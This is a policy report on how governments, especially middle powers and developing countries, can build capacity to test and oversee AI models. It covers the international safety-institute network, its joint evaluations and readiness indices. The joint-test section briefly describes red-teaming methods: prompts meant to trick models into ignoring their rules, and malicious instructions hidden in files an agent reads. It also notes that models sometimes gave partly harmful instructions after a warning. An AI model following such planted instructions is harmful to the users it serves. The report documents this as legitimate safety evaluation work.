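Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute would assess models and the new regulator would enforce the rules. This would keep testers separate from investigators, but the government set the institute's budget before giving it this job. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people to do the work were in the plan. On its present budget, the institute might manage a few assessments a year in one or two risk areas.

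### How the international network divides the work

Ten governments founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

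Members divide the work by subject. Singapore leads on languages and on testing whole applications, while the UK has led on cybersecurity. In July 2026 the Canadian institute published advice on what evaluators should disclose, and the French institute published advice on what to do first when money is short. Each member can then use methods that others developed. But the network has no common staff or budget, and no member has to accept another's results.

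The United States has a large influence on the network's methods. NIST (2026) stated that the early consensus reflected many of US CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. The methods may still be good, and testers everywhere benefit if developers can follow one approach. But the US influence makes the network a poor place for middle powers to plan how to depend less on the United States.

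### What the joint tests did

The network has run three joint tests. The first was a trial in 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The United States did not take part in the next two.

The second test compared how well safeguards work in English and in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts, and Singapore ran them all. A third model judged the answers, then people from the institutes checked its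 judgements.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. More than 80% of one model's answers were acceptable, and more than 60% of the other's. Both models did worst against attempts to trick them. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes began with a warning and then gave partly harmful instructions.

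These results are only indicative. The main analysis used a single run per language, few people checked each one, and some prompts were translated too literally. Both models also date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current frontier models. The more lasting finding is that the automated judge was useful as a first check but unreliable when an answer mixed safe and harmful content.

The third test covered agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The UK led the part on cybersecurity. Singapore led the other, which had 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The languages now included Hindi but no longer included Cantonese or Malay. Two agents were tested, one running on a large closed model and the other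 on a smaller open-weight model.

In some tasks, the testers asked the agent to do something criminal. In others, they gave it an innocent job but hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. The agents' tools were fake, so an agent that tried to send someone's money to a thief did no harm, but this also made the test less realistic.

The institutes cared more about how to test agents than about these two models' scores. According to AISI, earlier joint tests had shown that small changes in method could greatly change the results. If two countries get different scores for the same model, they have to rule out differences in their software and prompts before concluding anything about the model.

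Singapore has also organised smaller tests. It worked with South Korea to check whether agents could do routine office work without leaking data. Werner (2026) reported in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* that leaks remained a risk even when nobody was attacking the agent. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reported that attackers in a separate 2025 red-teaming exercise, which covered nine countries, succeeded more often in regional languages than in English.

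### The July 2026 guidance

In April 2026 the British government promised to publish best practice on evaluating models at the network's next meeting in July, Reuters reported. The guidance belongs to the whole network rather than to Britain. The network completed it around a meeting in Seoul, and Australia published it on 24 July.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and let software score the answers. It recommends roughly this process:

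1. Decide what the evaluation is for and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose tests that measure it. A test is little use if every good model gets nearly full marks, or if developers may have trained their models on the questions.
3. Try the model on a few questions to see how it behaves.
4. Improve the prompts and settings on a larger set, usually 70 to 80% of the questions.
5. Run the final test on the remaining 20 to 30%, which the evaluator has not looked at before.
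6. Keep full records, look for cheating and report how uncertain the result is.

Separating steps four and five stops an evaluator from adjusting the prompts until they suit particular questions, but it leaves a small final test. If the original test has 100 questions, the evaluator may report a score from only 25. A model that gets 20 of them right scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 91%. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) gives a narrower interval, 74% to 89%, for 83 correct answers out of 100. A small team that follows the guidance therefore needs large tests to tell good models apart.

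The guidance would help a new team avoid some common mistakes. But it doesn't cover building tests, interpreting results, red-teaming or measuring how much a model helps a human attacker, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. Governments most need experienced people for this work. The network sensibly started with the part of evaluation that is easiest to standardise, and plans to work on agents next.

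It also leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first. According to AISI's summary, the French institute recommends starting with the decision the evaluation should inform, running a cheap test, and going further only if that test finds something.

### Outside evaluators

A government without enough testers can also use the work of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations have tested more frontier models than most national institutes and can hire from anywhere. How far a government can rely on them depends on the answers to three questions.

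The first issue is who pays for evaluations. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Donors can change their priorities, and a foreign government has no say in what METR tests next. Commercial evaluators paid by developers have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit. A government could avoid this conflict by commissioning its own tests, if it kept enough experts to supervise them.

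Access still depends on the developer's permission, as it does for UK AISI. If the US government restricts foreigners' access, an evaluator in California may keep its access more easily than one in Sydney, but the Australian government would not necessarily see the California evaluator's findings.

Who owns the findings matters most to a government outside the agreement. A developer may insist on reviewing a report before publication, as when Anthropic redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Readers then can't tell whether the missing parts would change the conclusion. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Evaluators should probably also publish the terms of access and say who decided what to remove.

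Competition for these evaluators is about to grow. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If each audit took ten technical people, the six companies would need 60, more than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff. Some would be accountants or security inspectors whom AI institutes don't need. The rest would come from the small group of people governments also want to hire, and the companies can pay more.

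The audits might still help other governments if the companies published them in enough detail. But the auditors' clients will be American companies, working to a timetable that the American government sets. A middle power that wanted to know about Korean safeguards or Australian hospitals would have to ask separately.

### A shared testing body and its weaknesses

The least ambitious form of cooperation already exists. Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada let the institutes exchange methods and information, and Britain has proposed similar work with France and Germany. A coalition could go further by assigning each risk to one country, whose results the other members would accept. The most ambitious version would be a single testing body with shared staff, computers and access to models.

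The main argument for a shared body is scale. Australia, Canada and Singapore together spend roughly A$28–29 million a year on their institutes, less than a quarter of the British budget. If they put half of that into one team at British pay rates, they could employ about 60 to 75 technical staff. Each country could then draw on specialists in several risk areas, which none can easily afford alone. A developer would also have to give an unreleased model to only one group instead of three, which would reduce the risk of a leak.

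The most practical objection to sharing test results is secrecy. A result may contain a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, a developer's trade secrets or intelligence from a national agency. The Canadian institute suggests sharing sensitive details only with trusted governments and the developer, and publishing a safer summary. That works for many findings, but a developer that gave Britain a model in confidence may object if the results go to France and South Korea, and intelligence agencies won't share everything even with allies. Britain, Canada and Australia already work closely on intelligence, so they could start sharing results more easily than a larger group.

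Members would also contribute unequally. In the language test, Kenya's team checked Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that it did not choose the models or the measures. In the agent test, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, which made better use of its experts. A shared body could give every member the right to propose tests, regardless of how much it paid. The larger members might not accept this, because they would fund most of the staff time and computing for each test.

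A coalition built around Britain would depend heavily on one partner. If Australia had relied on UK AISI for early tests in September 2026, it would have gone without them for the same 17 days as Britain. UK AISI could also change its priorities after an election, or lose the two people who understood a test that Australia needed. Members could reduce this risk by making sure that at least two countries can run each important test.

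American control of access is the hardest problem, because pooling staff does nothing to solve it. Washington could ask developers to withhold models from a shared body as easily as from UK AISI. A coalition would have more bargaining power because it would represent more customers, especially if it included the EU, but its members would have to act together when a developer refused access, and some would be tempted to make a separate deal. Members could still test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as the network did with both models in the language test.

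On balance, exchanges of methods and staff are worth expanding now. A single international body would take years to negotiate, and before it tested anything, its members would need to agree on who could see the results. As an intermediate step, two or three institutes could share one team for one risk, such as cyber-attacks, and find out whether developers cooperate.

### What each country has to do for itself

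Some tests give the same result in any country. A model that can break into a simulated company network in London can also do so in Ottawa, so each country doesn't need to build its own network. Institutes can share test software, difficult tasks, ways of eliciting a model's abilities and tools for reading agents' records. Each country should still be able to repeat a sample of tests, as European aviation regulators could after the 737 MAX crashes.

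Language tests need people in the country, or at least native speakers who know it. Vij and colleagues found that translators had to adapt prompts to local culture, and that models often avoided a direct refusal in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. An English-speaking team with translation software could easily mistake a polite refusal for compliance. Checking the answers takes little time. If two models each answer 699 prompts, one person spending two minutes per answer could check all 1,398 in about 47 hours, and a second person could repeat the work for reliability.

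Domestic systems take more effort to test. Singapore's institute argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that people mostly use AI through an application built on top of a model. A welfare agency might connect a well-tested American model to its own records and accidentally let it tell one person about another's payments. UK AISI's results for the model would not show this. Someone who knows the agency's data, its staff and the law that applies to it has to test the application.

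A government can't share responsibility for handling its own incidents either. Foreign specialists could have helped interpret the Medicare agent's records, but Services Australia had to close the vulnerability and find out what had left its servers. Ministers then had to decide what to tell the public. A country with little money should probably make its first few hires for these jobs, before trying to copy tests that Britain already runs.

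## Measuring oversight capacity in developing countries

AI readiness indices are composite scores that rank countries on their preparation to use or govern AI. They cover far more countries than any comparison of AI institutes, so people often treat them as evidence of oversight capacity, although most of them measure something else. Kenya, for example, ranks 68th of 195 countries in a widely used index of government readiness, but a donor deciding where to fund AI specialists could not tell from that rank whether two or fifty people in Kenya can test a model.

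### How to build a readiness index

The builder of an index usually goes through four steps:

1. Choose indicators, such as the share of people who use the internet or whether the country has an AI strategy.
2. Rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 1, using (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of any country in the index.
3. Give each indicator a weight.
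4. Multiply each rescaled value by its weight and add the results.

Suppose the countries in an index have between 0 and 100 model testers each. A country with 10 testers scores (10 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.1. If the leading country doubles its team to 200, the country that still has 10 testers drops to 0.05. Rescaled scores show how a country compares with others, but a government that wants to know whether it has enough people for a job needs the actual number of testers.

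Adding the scores lets a country make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. In this invented example, two countries have scores out of 100 for strategy, infrastructure and oversight staff:

| | Strategy | Infrastructure | Oversight staff | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Country B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The arithmetic mean of the three scores puts country A first. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, puts country B first because A's zero on one score reduces its result to zero. The second ranking is more sensible for oversight, since A has a good strategy but nobody to carry it out.

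The builder could also rank B first by changing the weights. B leads the arithmetic ranking if oversight staff get more than 40% of the total weight and strategy and infrastructure split the rest equally, but few builders would give one indicator that much weight.

The geometric mean exaggerates small differences near zero. If A's staff score rose from 0 to 1, its overall score would jump from 0 to 17.5, and with a staff score of 17, A would overtake B. Miscounting a few testers could therefore move a country far up or down the table. The rescaling formula also gives the lowest country on each indicator a zero, so anyone who wants to multiply scores has to start the scale slightly above zero.

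A careful index publisher checks how much its choices of method affect the ranks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audited the Global Innovation Index, published by the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO, 2025). The auditors varied the weights, the treatment of missing data and the type of mean, and found that every published rank fell within the range that 90% of their simulations produced. This shows that the ranks are fairly robust to the method, but not that the indicators measure the right thing.

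### Three indices and a country diagnosis

The Government AI Readiness Index is published by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), covers 195 countries with 69 indicators in six pillars. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, which also includes regulation, the wider economy and protection from harm.

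The published scores are consistent with weights of 25% each for AI infrastructure and for AI development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. Applying these weights to the pillar scores reproduces the published totals for Brazil, India, France, the UK and the US to within 0.01 points. Half of a country's score therefore depends on factors such as computing, data, skilled workers and the strength of its AI industry.

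The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how ready 174 economies were to adopt AI as of 2023. It uses about 30 indicators in four equally weighted dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and average tariffs.

The dimensions have equal weights but different numbers of indicators, so the weight of each indicator varies. Infrastructure has ten indicators, each counting for 2.5% of the total, while regulation has two, each counting for 12.5%. One of the regulation indicators is a survey of opinions on how well the law adapts to digital businesses, and the other combines ratings of government effectiveness and accountability. A change in respondents' opinions of the law can therefore move a country's score five times as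 much as an equal change in its internet access.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the South African think tank Global Center on AI Governance, measures progress towards AI governance that respects human rights. The second edition, from July 2026, covers 135 countries and uses evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026). A local expert in each country collected evidence on government policy, civil society's involvement and the conditions that support both. The main improvement on the first edition is a sharper distinction between having a policy and carrying it out.

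For UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, introduced in 2023, a national team answers questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and technology, consults people inside and outside government, and writes a report with recommendations rather than a ranking. The report could include details that a composite score can't, such as that a regulator has three engineers and two vacancies, and that the vacancies exist because a bank pays twice as much. But readers can't easily compare countries from these reports, and a government that helps assess itself may prefer a lenient report.

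### What the indicators record about oversight

An indicator can measure published strategies and laws, general digital skills and equipment, or staff who can test or audit a model. Only the last is direct evidence that a government can check a developer's claims.

| | Strategies and laws | General skills and equipment | Staff who can test or audit a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government AI Readiness Index** | Policy capacity and governance pillars | Infrastructure, adoption and diffusion pillars | No separate pillar; resilience covers preparation for new risks |
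| **AI Preparedness Index** | Adaptability of the law | Most indicators, including science graduates and digital skills | None |
| **Global Index on Responsible AI** | Laws, policies and guidelines | AI literacy and retraining | Oversight bodies and budgets count as evidence of implementation |
| **UNESCO's assessment** | Described in a country report | Described in a country report | Can appear in the report, without a score |

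The Government AI Readiness Index gives Egypt and Serbia 100 for policy capacity, the same as the UK and more than the US or China, which both get 92.5. Countries score well on this pillar if they have a clear national policy, resources and international cooperation. Egypt's score may well be fair on those terms, but it doesn't show that Egypt can test frontier models as well as the UK can.

The resilience pillar seems closer to measuring oversight, because it includes monitoring risks to national safety. Kenya ranks 18th globally on this pillar, scoring 70.7 to Canada's 67.6. Iida and colleagues note that Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but Canada does too, so membership does not explain the difference. It would be surprising if Kenya were better prepared than Canada to find a dangerous ability in a new model.

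Older editions of the index put even more weight on documents. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes how the 2024 edition averaged indicators within ten dimensions, then dimensions within three pillars, then the pillars. Having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, so it was worth a twelfth of the total score. The development of AI skills in the public sector was one of four indicators in another dimension, so it was worth a forty-eighth, a quarter as much as having a strategy.

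AI strategies are also becoming less informative about oversight capacity as more countries write them. Stanford HAI finds that they are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. The Global Index on Responsible AI is more informative because it also covers implementation. Of the policy frameworks it recorded as in force, only 55% showed any sign of implementation, and in the Global South only 45% did. 78% of the frameworks there were also non-binding, compared with 42% in richer countries.

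The Africa AI Governance Index, a newer regional index, has similar results. It is described in *Bridging the Gap*, published by the Kenyan legal organisation Lawyers Hub, and scores all 54 African states on 80 indicators. Every part of the continent scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. About 15 states had adopted a national AI framework and 24 more were drafting one, but protected budgets and independent oversight bodies were very rare. Lawyers Hub concludes that the next phase should be about "budgets and staff, not more documents".

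### Brazil, Kenya and India

Comparing index scores with staffing records is difficult because few developing countries publish the records. Brazil is the best case for this comparison. Its data protection agency, the ANPD, has become the country's main regulator of digital services.

| | Brazil | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, rank of 195 | 22nd | 68th | 27th |
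| Policy capacity score in that index | 88 | 69 | 96 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, score | 63.3 | 39.5 | Outside Asia's top five |
| Staff on record | 157 at the ANPD in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff able to test a model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Known part in international model tests | None | Fraud tasks and checks of Kiswahili answers | None |

The ANPD told Brazil's Chamber of Deputies that its staff had grown from 50 in 2021 to 157 in 2025. Its total workforce that September was 218, more than a quarter of whom were contractors and interns. Also in 2025, the agency ran a selection process for up to 213 temporary staff, and the government created 200 permanent posts for specialists in regulating data protection, to be filled through a public exam. A February 2026 law, *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), covers both the agency and the new career track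 for these specialists.

The lawyers Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, put the potential staff of Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, at more than 400 in 2026, an eightfold increase in five years. Growth on that scale would show that a middle-income country can build a regulator quickly, but the figure includes unfilled posts. The ANPD's staff grew by only 16 in 2025, so the agency would have to recruit much faster to fill 413 new posts.

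It is also unclear how many of these people understand AI models. Lobato (2026) reported in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that in September 2026 the agency was still setting up an AI centre to gain technical staff and equipment. Lucas Anjos, the official in charge, said AI was already among the main concerns of the agency's enforcement and regulation teams, regardless of what happened to the AI bills before Congress.

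The ANPD buys some of its expertise from outside consultants. Queiroz (2026) reported in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria* that the agency had transferred R$5.44 million to the UN Development Programme (UNDP) to hire them. Five of the consultants' contracts, worth R$82,847 each, were for studies of subjects such as AI, digital advertising and the protection of children. The money is Brazil's own, so the agency depends on consultants rather than on foreign aid.

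Consultants make sense for a one-off study, but these studies concern the agency's central duties. In the terms of reference for another project, the ANPD asked for a database of laws, certifications and good practice for its security incident team. When the consultant leaves, the team loses the person who decided what belonged in the database. Queiroz also found that candidates needed a doctorate, but it could be in a different field from the work, so counting consultants with doctorates would overstate the agency's expertise.

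Even so, the ANPD has done some oversight. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and it lifted the order the following month after Meta agreed to changes. Issuing the order required legal power and people who could read a privacy policy, but it did not require a red team. The agency has also chosen three companies to test AI products in a regulatory sandbox.

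Public records contain less about Kenya, with no readily available figures for the budget or staff of its AI oversight. This gap is easy to miss when the country ranks respectably. The best evidence of its capacity is work that Kenyans have completed, such as the Kiswahili checks and ten fraud tasks they contributed to the joint tests described in the previous section. A handful of people can do that work, so it shows that Kenya has some capacity but not how much.

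Kenya and its neighbours also have trouble keeping specialists. Lawyers Hub estimates that only 3% of the world's AI talent lives in Africa, and blames low pay and limited university courses for pushing people abroad or into remote jobs for foreign employers. Migration figures don't count the remote workers, or a London professor who joins Google DeepMind, because neither emigrates.

India, by contrast, could staff a testing team of 100 with only about one in 500 of its AI authors and inventors. The government has also acquired 38,000 specialised chips and committed almost US$1.3 billion to AI infrastructure over five years, which averages about three times UK AISI's annual budget. With that many people and computers, India could probably turn its institute into a good testing body within a few years if it chose to.

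Iida and colleagues' index ranks India 27th, while the IMF's ranked it 72nd with a score of 0.49 out of 1, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. Both ranks can be reasonable, because India has an active government and a large technology sector, but many of its people have poor internet access or little schooling, which the IMF's indicators reflect. Neither rank helps much in judging whether India can audit a developer.

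### What the indices are good for

The strongest argument for indices is that they cover countries such as Benin, Bhutan and Bolivia, on which hardly anyone would otherwise collect comparable information. Researchers can then look for patterns across countries. World Bank researchers, for example, used the IMF's scores to find countries that do better than the structure of their economies would predict. A poor country can learn more from a comparison with those countries than from one with Singapore.

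Indices also attract politicians' attention. A digital minister who wants money for a regulator can show the finance minister that a neighbouring country ranks higher. EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* says the index's first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia. The claim is plausible, though EWMI, a development organisation, is a partner in the project and so has an interest in making it. Local researchers who spend months collecting evidence may also learn enough to advise their own governments.

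The IMF's index does not count model testers because the IMF set out to measure something else. It advises readers to use the index to find areas for improvement rather than to rank countries, and warns that several indicators are based on people's perceptions. Many of the problems arise when readers treat a score for adopting AI as a score for governing it.

However, the errors can be large. Oxford Insights had to replace the December 2025 version of its index because the scores and ranks were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported the Philippines in 49th, behind Indonesia in 42nd. In the corrected version a month later, the Philippines was 43rd and Indonesia 46th. South Korea rose from eighth to fifth, and Taiwan fell from 26th to 31st.

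Changes in method also make it hard to track a country over time. China rose from 23rd to eighth and Spain from 31st to 13th between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the 2025 edition had a new question, new indicators and new weights, so the ranks don't show how much either country improved. Some of the rise may be real, and Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher still.

Missing data is a greater problem for poorer countries. The IMF gives a score for a dimension if the country has data for at least a quarter of the indicators in it, so a human capital score could rest on only three of 11 indicators. Such a score looks just as precise in the final table as one based on all 11.

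The most serious criticism is that the ranking can encourage governments to publish strategies instead of building testing teams. A strategy can be published in a few months, whereas a testing team takes years to build and may not change a country's score at all. Jamaica published an AI strategy and rose from 122nd to 99th. Because the ranking's method also changed, it is impossible to say how much the strategy contributed, and the strategy may be a good one. But a country with only one competent official has some reason to have that person write a strategy rather than check the welfare ministry's new software.

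### Six direct measures

A donor, parliament or auditor could learn more about oversight from six facts than from most of these scores:

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff in post | People who have tested or audited an AI system in the past year | Vacant posts, job titles and unrelated doctorates |
| Turnover | How many of them left during the year, and for what kind of employer | A stable headcount, which can hide constant replacement |
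| Access agreements | Which developers, which versions of their models and for how long | A general promise to cooperate |
| Power to demand records | The law that grants it, and how often officials have used it | A power that nobody has tried to use |
| Computing budget | Money or machine time reserved for tests this year | A national total that mostly serves companies |
| Completed evaluations | Tests finished, with the method and at least a public summary | Announcements and pilot projects |

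The UK would score very well on most of these measures, but it would get a zero for the power to demand records and a blank for turnover. Its policy capacity score in the Government AI Readiness Index is 100 out of 100. Brazil would get credit for a legal power that it has used against a large developer, and it would also have to report how many of its 157 staff can examine a model.

The six facts should stay separate. Adding them together would recreate the problem with Country A, because a government with no testers could raise its total by signing more agreements. Minimum levels would be more useful than a total. For instance, a donor might want at least two qualified people for each type of system a government claims to check.

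Collecting the facts would take little extra work. The Global Index on Responsible AI already has more than 68,000 data points for 135 countries, or about 500 per country, so six more for each would add about 1%. The index's local experts could ask the regulator for a staff list and a sample of its evaluations. They would need to read the sample because a ministry could list its IT staff as AI testers.

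Some governments would refuse to answer, for security reasons or out of embarrassment, and an index could publish those refusals. A country that depends on foreign help might even benefit from admitting that it has no qualified staff, if donors gave money to fill gaps rather than to reward high ranks.

### What a small team should do first

A country with five specialists should probably start with its own government's use of AI, which the Global Index on Responsible AI found to be the weakest area. Only 18% of countries required public disclosure of the algorithms their governments use, and the index found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries.

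The first step could be to compile a register of every AI system that ministries use, what it is used to decide and who supplied it. This takes persistence more than technical skill, and two administrators could do much of it. The specialists could then concentrate on the few systems used to decide who receives a benefit, a medical appointment or a police visit.

A government that buys AI software has leverage over the supplier that it lacks over frontier developers. Before a welfare ministry signs a contract for an AI assistant, its lawyers can insist on a trial with local cases, access to the system's logs and a phone call within a day or two of any serious incident. These terms don't require a new law, and the supplier has a reason to agree because it wants the sale. An engineer should help write them, since logs that omit the instructions given to the model may be useless after an accident.

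An oversight team is safer in an audit office or data protection agency, which often already has the power to demand records. It should not report to the ministry that buys the AI systems. In a country where the police misuse facial recognition, for example, five excellent engineers inside the interior ministry could make the abuse more efficient.

Neighbouring countries could share some of this work. Lawyers Hub argues that most African states can't control their computing, data and rules alone, and that groups of neighbours are the smallest units that could. The argument seems right for expensive computers and rare specialists. For example, Kenyans who can judge AI models' answers in Kiswahili could also help Tanzania.

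### What UN capacity building has delivered

The UN has mostly produced meetings, reports and standards so far. In 2025 it launched an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can compare approaches. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, the same month the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva. According to Lawyers Hub, the report confirmed that the Global South remains largely excluded from developing and governing AI.

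The panel could save small governments some work, because an official in Lusaka can read its summary of the evidence instead of hundreds of papers. The dialogue gives countries that seldom take part in such talks a chance to be heard, though neither the panel nor the dialogue is designed to supply regulators with engineers.

UN agencies do more practical work. Besides its country assessments, UNESCO has helped Caribbean governments write a shared AI policy roadmap. A project by ITU (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency, aims to develop standards for AI readiness and build countries' capacity to use them, with support from China's industry ministry and Saudi Arabia. ITU does not list trained evaluators or finished tests among the project's results. UNDP has given Brazil a way to hire consultants, which helps its data protection authority (ANPD) now but may delay the agency in developing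 its own experts.

The most concrete result may be the convention on decent work in the platform economy that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted on 12 June 2026. It has little to do with testing models, but Lawyers Hub points out that it could protect the Africans who label data and moderate content for AI companies, a group that no national AI strategy in its study explicitly covered. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, but labour inspectors could enforce much of it with skills they already have.

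If the UN also wants to build capacity to test AI, it could pay part of the salaries of a few specialists in each country for four or five years, on condition that the government then takes over the cost. The UN would then have to report how many specialists were still in their jobs two years after its funding ended, which is a better measure of capacity building than workshop attendance.
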